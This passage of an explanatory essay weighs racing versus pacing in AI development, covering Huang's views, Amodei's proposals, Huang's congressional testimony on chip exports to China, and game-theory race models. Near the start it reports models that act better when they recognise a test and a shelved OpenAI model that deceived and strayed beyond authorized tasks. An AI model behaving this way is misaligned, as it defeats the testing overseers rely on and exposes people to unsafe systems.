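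Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from behaving better when observed. Companies rely largely on testing to decide whether a product is ready. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a company could follow Huang's rule sincerely and still ship something unsafe.

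Huang's rule did work at OpenAI. On 28 September, five days after the Klein interview came out, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, whose story Reuters was following, described more deception by the model and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

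OpenAI voluntarily gave up a planned release while its competitors were still releasing models. This is what Huang says a responsible company does. It also counts against the more fatalistic accounts of competition, in which no lab can hold anything back without falling behind.

But OpenAI shelved a model it had already built. The decision protected customers, but during training and testing only the company's containment protected the people and networks exposed to the model. A model that has trouble staying within authorized tasks is risky to test, and the July breach happened during such a test. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, so the case shows only that one company's checks worked once.

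The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A lab that releases models more slowly but builds them as fast as before is not pacing. The gap between what it has and what the public can see will widen, and outsiders will know less about the most capable systems.

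Kennedy's November interview with Hinton had a headline about a coming AI "Chernobyl". The comparison suits this objection well, since the reactor there exploded during a safety test in 1986.

### "Companies with agency"

Klein also asked Huang about race dynamics, citing the July letter, whose signers had said competition makes it very hard for any one company to slow down alone. Huang did not accept this. "These are companies with agency," he said, adding that he could not believe some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to launch untested products.

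The signers were worried about competitors, but Huang's answer was about the public. Two companies that fear each other can both release early even if no customer asks them to. Both choose freely, but they end up with a pace that neither would have chosen for the industry.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for Huang, since the company resisted whatever pressure it was under. But the decision was fairly easy, because the model had failed the company's own tests and releasing it would have invited lawsuits and embarrassment. It is harder to hold back a model that has passed its tests when the staff suspect that the tests aren't good enough. The company then has no failed test to justify the delay, its investors can see a rival's product on sale, and the extra months of work may find nothing. Agreements and laws would make the most difference in such cases.

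Huang's point about agency also applies to his own company. The Search Engine podcast episode *One man could slow down AI. He won’t. Why?* (2026) calls him "arguably the one person who could slow down the AI race". This is an exaggeration, because Google and Amazon make their own chips and AMD would gladly take Nvidia's customers. Nvidia could probably slow the race for a while, at great financial cost, until competitors filled the gap. If Huang cited those competitors as his reason for not trying, he would be making the same argument he rejected from the labs.

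### Amodei's second essay

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned his September appeal into an outline for legislation. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. A lab that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

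Two of these measures fill gaps in what Huang had said to Klein. He wanted to shut down labs that can't contain their experiments, but somebody needs the authority to do that. A government that can block risky training could act before an experiment starts, whereas a court awards damages only after the harm, and usually only if a victim sues. The wait addresses internal use, which Huang's advice, "don't ship the product," leaves out, so a lab could follow that advice while an unreleased model designed its successor.

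A wait of 60 to 90 days allows time for some serious checking. The evaluator METR, for example, published its investigation of the OpenAI breach about five weeks after the company disclosed it. Such a wait is too short for the kind of research Amodei hoped for in September, when he spoke of an extra year or two, unless many of them add up.

Whether the United States can afford the wait depends on its lead over China, which in September Amodei had treated as the limit on how much democracies could slow down. The cost is smaller than 60 to 90 days, because staff and older models keep working in the meantime. Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. In a 90-day wait, the lab does 90 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken 45 days with the new model, so it has lost 45 days. In general, if the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

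*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, each wait sets a developer back 30 to 45 days. In December 2025, Huang estimated a six-month lead, which would cover four to six waits if Chinese developers did not wait and otherwise kept pace. With two much stronger models a year, the lead would last two to three years. If the new model made research ten times as fast, each wait would set a developer back 54 to 81 days, and the lead would cover only two or three. The wait therefore causes the longest setback when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when Amodei thinks the checks matter most. An American law could not impose the wait on a lab in Beijing, so Amodei would still need an agreement with China or some way to keep the lead from shrinking.

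Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Huang had made a milder version of the charge in July.

Parts of the plan could favor established labs. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small lab a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, so a company growing into a frontier lab would face a barrier in expenses that established labs can easily afford. The government would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would be regulating.

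The wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would first delay whichever lab builds a much stronger model, and Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the industry. A lab that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for a rule that gives competitors two or three months to catch up each time it pulls ahead.

At the All-In Summit, Huang had compared the AI auditors he prefers to financial auditors, whom companies generally choose and pay. An auditor who depends on a lab for next year's contract is at least as easy to capture as a government agency.

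## November and December 2026: Huang's resignation, return and testimony

In November 2026, the month of Amodei's second essay, Huang resigned and then got his job back. Congress then questioned him under oath about China, first in private for nearly 12 hours and two days later at a public hearing.

### Eleven days out of office

Jensen Huang's resignation became public around 12 November. CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* (2026) reported that he was stepping down amid revelations of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The woman, Alice Huang, is a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of connections to Chinese intelligence, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Jensen Huang told Congress that he never believed she was a spy and never gave her confidential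 information.

He was back 11 days after the announcement. On 23 November President Trump told CNBC that he had talked to Nvidia's board and "convinced them", as CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board* (2026) reports. Huang later testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered the board the administration's reassurance. Officials would tell the directors that Huang's return posed no national security risk and that he had done nothing unlawful, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). (NPR dates the resignation itself to 23 November. That must be a slip, since newspapers were discussing his departure a week earlier.)

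The administration that gave the reassurance had an interest in the matter, since it had approved Nvidia's H200 sales to China and its Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed.

### The halt in H200 sales

While Huang was out, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, although it had licenses to do so. Neither ABC News's 1 December description of the halt nor Huang's written statement to the Senate two days later mentioned a resumption, so the halt was probably still in effect when he testified.

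It came just as sales were picking up. Licensed sales were small through July, while the Chinese government "restricted" them, in the words of a company filing that the Associated Press cites on AsiaOne. They reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter. So Chinese companies did want the H200, at least once Beijing let them buy it, which helps Huang's case a little.

By Huang's own argument, the halt sends those customers to Huawei, so he has a reason to restart shipments, though doing so while Congress is writing new export rules would be awkward. Nvidia never explained the halt. The people running the company that fortnight may have viewed China differently from Huang, or they may just have wanted to stay out of trouble.

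### What Huang argued in writing

Huang gave the House committees a five-page statement on 1 December. He wrote that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry and give Huawei an opening, and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that national security requires some boundaries. "Within those boundaries, I believe America is stronger when US companies compete," he wrote.

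Huang's boundaries still allow a lot. He also told the House that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America, according to the chairmen's summary in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H200's, and its B200 chip is well over the limit for case-by-case licensing.

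This is consistent with Huang's principle that America should get the most advanced chips first, because Nvidia had begun shipping the newer Vera Rubin systems by November. But the principle guarantees America a lead of only about one generation, since each new generation Nvidia releases makes the previous one eligible for China.

In January, Amodei had rejected the reasoning behind such sales. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote, because they were determined to build their own industry regardless and American chips would only give them a boost in the meantime. Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases are consistent with his argument. So are the $2.4 billion of sales, since a country that plans to become independent in several years still needs chips this year.

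Huang's Senate statement of 3 December was shorter and more cautious, with nothing about Huawei or the effect of a ban. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that open models matter to American innovation, but added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

He also wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. The admission is surprising because he had spent the previous year and a half explaining how chip sales would affect the balance between the United States and China. He may have meant only the methods foreign governments use to get restricted technology, which he mentions in the next sentence, but his critics had been worried about those same methods.

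### Diversion and Megaspeed

House questioners asked Huang at length about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold the company, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on it, or why the sales stopped. He said he had discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, but did not recall the details. He also said he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips.

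The committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in a transcript of 253 pages, a little more than one a page in total. The number is less damning than it looks, because a chief executive doesn't follow every customer and a witness under oath has good reason not to guess. But Huang had 27 days to prepare and must have expected questions about Megaspeed.

The committee's Republican majority wrote these summaries, and they aren't always consistent. On 1 December it reported that Huang was "not aware" of Chinese intelligence services' interest in his technology, but on 4 December it said he claimed not to recall whether he was aware of it.

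The contrast with his earlier assurances is clear without relying on such fine points. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) notes that he had once professed certainty on several of these subjects:

| Subject | Huang in 2025 | Huang in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | "No evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Believes that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled |
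| China's military | Could not rely on American chips | Not aware that it used Nvidia chips, and not familiar with their military uses |
| Export controls | "A failure" | Sees a need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips |

Huang's most serious change of position was on smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate committee (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November 2025 he had said there was no diversion. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list five months before that.

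Huang testified that he learned of the listing only afterward and did not know the reason for it. If he had learned of it by November 2025, he made his flat denial knowing that his company had cut off a customer under investigation. Otherwise, he was assuring the public about something he had not checked with his staff. The listing doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted anything, so his denial may have been sincere, but it was careless at best.

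His testimony about China's military has a similar problem. In July 2025 he had told CNN there was no need to worry about military use. He now said he would defer to the US government on such questions. But he had spent much of 2025 telling the government what its policy should be, which makes his deference less reasonable than it would be from a chip designer who had stayed out of the debate.

### His defense

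Huang said it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had broken no US law, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026). In his Senate statement, he wrote that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed was passing them to China or planned to.

That sentence depends on what Nvidia believed, and therefore on how hard it looked. A company that asked few questions could truthfully say the same. Huang did offer some evidence that Nvidia had looked, testifying that its staff visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing to support the smuggling claims. But chips can be moved after a visit, and seeing them in the right building doesn't show an inspector who is using them over the internet.

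His point about the supply chain was better. Other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which then go to data centers and cloud services, and he told the House that this process had "too many points of leakages". Nvidia has since developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. It has also created a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. These steps are sensible, but they make his joke a year earlier about smuggling a two-ton machine look worse.

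On 4 December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its investigation of Huang's actions had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting, and it delayed its quarterly filing. Such weaknesses concern the reliability of a company's accounts, so they don't show that Nvidia's export checks failed, but they make it harder to trust what Nvidia says about the quality of its internal checks in general.

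Republican Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had said he wanted to learn how the relationship had "influenced Nvidia's philosophy". Huang testified that Alice Huang never lobbied him to oppose export controls or to press Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. His testimony is the only evidence on this so far. But Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain his position on China, and he has defended it with the same arguments since May 2025.

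### What lawmakers said

Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the hearing on 3 December by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and still was. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify his sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The gap between his 2025 statements and his testimony is good evidence that he was wrong, but the public record doesn't establish that he knew it at the time, as he must have for the statements to be lies.

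Republicans were about as critical. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned his credibility and wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses the chips, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

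In the House, Rep. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, raised Nvidia's $25 million donation toward Trump's White House ballroom, which came a month before the administration allowed H200 sales. Huang said the two were unrelated. The timing makes the question fair, but Huang had been arguing for such sales in public for months and could have persuaded the administration without a donation.

The chairmen of the two House committees released the transcript on 4 December and accused Huang of "willful blindness to his role in our national security". The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang said he had no knowledge of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Two days later CBS's *60 Minutes* featured Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton,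 a Republican, along with Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had questioned Huang in the House. All three discussed their concerns about Huang in CBS News' *The lawmakers pressing Nvidia's Jensen Huang for answers* (2026).

### New rules and bills

The Commerce Department's licensing rule for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, while Huang was out of office. Existing data centers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so Chinese developers had probably not yet felt the rule's full effect when Huang testified.

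The rule does little about smuggling, which was already illegal. The government can reduce smuggling mainly through inspections and prosecutions. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has also restricted seven Asian firms.

Congress could go further. Lawmakers were debating chip controls as part of the annual defense authorization bill when Huang resigned, and The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that his exit might make American policy stricter. The House had already passed Lawler's separate bill on remote access. If Congress wrote the November rule into law, the Commerce Department could no longer withdraw it on its own, and Congress would have to repeal it.

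The two House chairmen wanted Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. A bill would normally need the signature of Trump, who had just helped put Huang back in charge of Nvidia.

CBS News' *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips* (2026) reports that China warned Washington against new controls after the resignation. The warning seems a little inconsistent with Huang's remark in May that China had all the chips it needed, though governments routinely object to sanctions.

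### Selling chips and slowing down

The House Foreign Affairs Committee highlighted 13 passages of the transcript, and the Select Committee highlighted six. None of them is about how fast companies should develop frontier AI. In his Senate statement, Huang mentioned winning "the AI race" but did not return to his September call for speed or to the proposals for pacing.

The senators' opening statements show that a person's view on the pace of AI development doesn't determine their view on chip exports to China. Scott said that there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence and that losing was "not an option". Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Both want to keep advanced chips out of China. Amodei agrees with them about chips and wants AI development to slow down, while Huang wants it to move fast and wants to sell chips to China.

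Huang could therefore be wrong about every chip that reached China and still be right that AI should advance quickly. If faster AI would bring better medicine sooner, it would do so whether or not Megaspeed broke the law.

The testimony makes Huang a less credible source of facts about China, and the argument for racing depends on such facts. In December 2025, a few weeks after saying there was no diversion, he put the American lead in models at about six months. He may have known more about models than about his own customers, but anyone deciding how long America can safely delay should want an estimate from somebody who has measured the gap.

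Tighter controls could also change that gap. If the November rule and better enforcement slowed Chinese developers by a quarter, American companies could slow by a quarter too and stay just as far ahead. Scott wants China cut off so that America can win the race, but cutting it off would also give American companies more room to slow down.

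## Testing the argument against models of a technology race

How much room a lead gives depends on what the follower would do to catch up. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of their work on AI starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

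### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winning team's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same definitions for companies.

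Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

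The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. This matches the paper's result. (Lower levels of safety can be stable too, if the follower is already taking risks it would regret taking if it won. *D*/*e* is where two teams would stop if they started from full safety and kept undercutting each other.)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, it chooses *s* = 1 and there is no risk. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these figures are not forecasts. But in the model, how safely the leader acts can depend as much on how the follower feels about losing as on the size of the lead.

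In the dangerous case, both teams would be better off if both were fully safe. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would get it almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it cuts its safety first.

More competitors and more information about capabilities both usually make the race more dangerous. Teams that can see a close rival take fewer safety precautions than teams that have to guess. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster with two teams is 50 percent if they know nothing about anyone's capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

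### A leader who ignores its rivals

The leader in this model cuts safety only because the follower might overtake it. Without the follower, the leader's payoff is *s*, so it would choose full safety. A leader who really acted "irrespective of anybody else" would therefore go as slowly as the model allows.

Huang did not mean that, and he was probably arguing from AI's benefits. The model leaves out any benefit from getting AI sooner, since a safe AI is worth 1 whether it arrives this year or in ten years. Ignoring rivals justifies going at full speed only if speed is valuable in itself or the risk is zero.

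A calculation with a single developer and no rivals shows how these two conditions work. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that launching a powerful AI now carries a 3 percent risk of losing everything, that a year of safety work would cut the risk to 2 percent, and that the year's delay would cost 0.5 percent of the AI's total value:

- Launching now is worth 0.97.
- Waiting a year is worth 0.98 × 0.995, or about 0.975.

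Waiting a year is slightly better, and would remain so unless the delay lost a little over 1 percent of the total value. If there were no risk to begin with, launching now would be worth 1 and waiting 0.995, so any delay would reduce the value. Launching now would therefore be better if Huang's "0% chance" covered every serious risk, but waiting would be better if a year's work could reduce any such risk by about half a percentage point.

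The same reasoning limits how long a developer should wait. A second year of waiting that cut the risk from 2 to 1.5 percent would barely be worthwhile. A third year that cut it to 1.25 percent would not be, so the developer should launch instead.

Huang could dispute the estimate that a one-year delay loses half a percent of the benefits. That figure is about right for someone who counts 200 years of steady benefits, because one year is then 1/200 of the total. Someone who counts only the next 50 years loses 2 percent and should launch at once. People who care mostly about patients alive today therefore have a better case for hurrying than people who care mostly about the distant future, even if they agree about the risk.

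A rival makes waiting much harder to justify when the risk is small. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the rival would be just as careful. In the example, a one-year delay stops being worthwhile if it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than about one percentage point. But if the delay cut the risk from 20 percent to 10, the developer could accept an increase of about 21 points. So someone who puts the danger at a few percent can reasonably worry more about China than about the danger, but someone with Geoffrey Hinton's higher estimates mostly can't.

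### What if safety costs no speed?

Huang would probably reject the model's starting assumption, because he told the Dreamforce audience that companies could have both speed and safety. People who build these models usually assume otherwise. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, explicitly assumes that careful developers pay more and move more slowly than careless ones.

If Huang is completely right, the team with the highest capability wins regardless of its precautions, so nobody gains by neglecting safety and everyone chooses full safety. The racing argument would then be harmless, and the case for pacing would be much weaker.

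He doesn't need to be completely right, though. If the score is *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the speed lost to full safety, the leader's safety becomes *D*/(*ke*). When *k* is lower, the follower has to give up more safety to gain the same ground. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving *k* from 1 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and cutting it by 60 percent raises safety to 1. Better sandboxes and automatic monitoring, which Nvidia sells, could help by lowering *k*. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research toward methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

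But some safety work takes time and is hard to speed up. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), using a framework from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the level of AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the level it can handle safely. The problem arises when the frontier passes the safety range. Racing developers spend less time at each capability level, so they do less safety research with models at that level before they build the next ones.

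Huang could reply that today's models do much of the research themselves, so a month of safety work now achieves more than a month did in 2023. This is a good reply if labs use the models as much for safety as for capability. But he advised the labs to move researchers and computing power into safety, which implies that safety takes resources from other work. OpenAI also said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

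### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

The claim that China will race whatever America does usually describes a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is the wrong game for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The paper accepts the assumptions of people who want to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But if both states know this, the one that is behind has a reason to attack its rival's data centers before the rival succeeds. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control,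 the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

If these dangers are large enough, both states prefer that neither builds it, and each wants to race only if it thinks the other will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits the text only if the column player's number comes first.)

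With those payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even quite unreliable inspections could be good enough. But the result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of confidence would make holding back the better choice.

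Katzke and Futerman also show how a sensible state could end up racing. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, it would do better to hold back.

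They think control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors might learn other secrets. They are more hopeful about controlling the largest frontier projects, because enormous data centers are hard to hide. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024 because businesses everywhere use frontier models, so limits would cost them more and inspectors would have to look into ordinary commercial work.

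Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the 2013 model to two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, relative to the value of a safe win and, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, let the harm exceed that value.

Putting numbers into their formulas for a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win, gives these results:

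| | States exactly level | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing is stable | *C* below about 1.6 | *C* below about 1.4 |
| Both pausing and both racing are stable | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Only a joint pause is stable | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

In the second row, the states face a trust problem that diplomacy could solve. The third row complicates Amodei's argument. A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but it also makes the follower keep going, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

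The winner's advantage matters as much as *C*. If the loser of a race between equals kept 30 percent of the value of winning, a joint pause could be stable at a *C* of about 0.8, half the earlier figure. If the loser kept all of it, pausing would be best at any value of *C*. So if it makes no difference who gets there first, as Huang said in 2025, the racing argument fails in this model. One could still argue for speed from AI's benefits, because the model includes no loss from delay itself.

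Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because experts, voters and governments increasingly see the danger. Their evidence on governments is mostly summits and safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. In September 2026 the American president called talk of the danger a hoax. States act according to how serious they believe the danger is, and the White House evidently believed it was small.

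### When rivals can watch and respond

In both of these models, each side chooses once, but real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this kind of race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they say was prompted by Amodei's September essay.

Two companies each choose a speed from zero to full at every moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. When the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and that risk never falls as the gap widens.

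Racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low, and pacing is the only stable one when it is high. At risk levels in between, either can last. Pacing here doesn't require goodwill, because when the companies are level and close to the safety threshold, each waits out of its own wish to avoid the disaster and its knowledge that the other could start racing.

A risk low enough to make racing more profitable can still be uncomfortably high. Suppose that profits grow 10 percent a year when both companies race, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing together then beats racing together only if the risk of disaster is above about 5 percent a year. At 4 percent, both companies earn more by racing, despite about a one-in-three chance of a disaster within ten years. The companies count only their own lost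 profits, but a government that also counted the victims would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

Huang hopes better engineering will allow fast development. In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances at close to capability's maximum rate.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information was dangerous, because teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. When companies can respond to each other, seeing that a rival has kept its promise gives them a reason to keep their own. Real developers do respond to each other, so Fudenberg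 and Koh's model is the better guide to pacing, and it supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the labs.

Racing makes that openness harder to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to encourage secrecy. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on general AI in 37 countries, so an agreement between two companies or two countries might not be enough for long.

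People don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a repeated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general appetite for risk mattered less. The game was simple and these patterns come from exploratory analysis, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments. Still, it suggests that trying to keep China far behind could make Chinese labs less careful. The 2013 model ignores the loser's precautions, even though a Chinese lab could have a serious accident without winning the race.

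### How far behind China is

The best recent evidence on computing power comes from satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this estimate with Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

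In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach about 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

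The study also supports Katzke and Futerman's argument that outsiders can spot a large project. But the images could not show what the chips were computing, and the upper end of the estimate is almost four times the lower end.

A country's largest site is a poor measure of its total computing power, and Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power in total as China.

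Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, a little longer than Huang estimated in December 2025. Brookings says "several months or more". In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months as Washington tightened controls and American labs made it harder to train on their models' answers.

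The gap looks much smaller in Arena scores, where China had nearly caught up by March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported by Fortune (2026). Those scores come from people who compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. A model can be almost as pleasant to talk to and still be well behind at long, difficult tasks, which matter more for speeding up AI research. Public scores also leave out models that labs keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though nobody has measured the gap precisely.

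It may seem odd that seven times the computing power gives such a short lead. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* addressed the same puzzle for a fivefold advantage and a lead of three to six months. It explained the short lead partly by the fact that both countries divide their chips among many users, so the best American lab does not have the whole country's advantage. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American labs paid to discover.

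The model of 2013 has no months in it, so a lead in months needs converting. One way is to ask how much sooner a follower would finish if it dropped every precaution. If that would save two years, the upper end of the extra research time Amodei wanted, a six-month lead is a quarter of it, and *D* = 0.25. The leader's safety is then as follows:

| American lead | *D* | Safety if *e* = 0.5 | Safety if *e* = 1 |
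|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 months | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The probabilities are artificial, but the comparison between rows is useful. Three extra months of lead raise safety by 25 points if enmity is 0.5. The result also depends on the assumption that full precautions take two years. If they took only one, a six-month lead would be enough for full safety at the same level of enmity.

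### What chip sales would do to the lead

Selling China more chips would probably reduce *D*. Epoch AI expects that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. So a large share of any chips sold could well be used to build better models.

The number of chips exported matters a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 does 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, so three million would equal about 37 Horingers. Actual sales have been far smaller. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's latest quarter would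 be about 80,000 chips, or roughly one Horinger.

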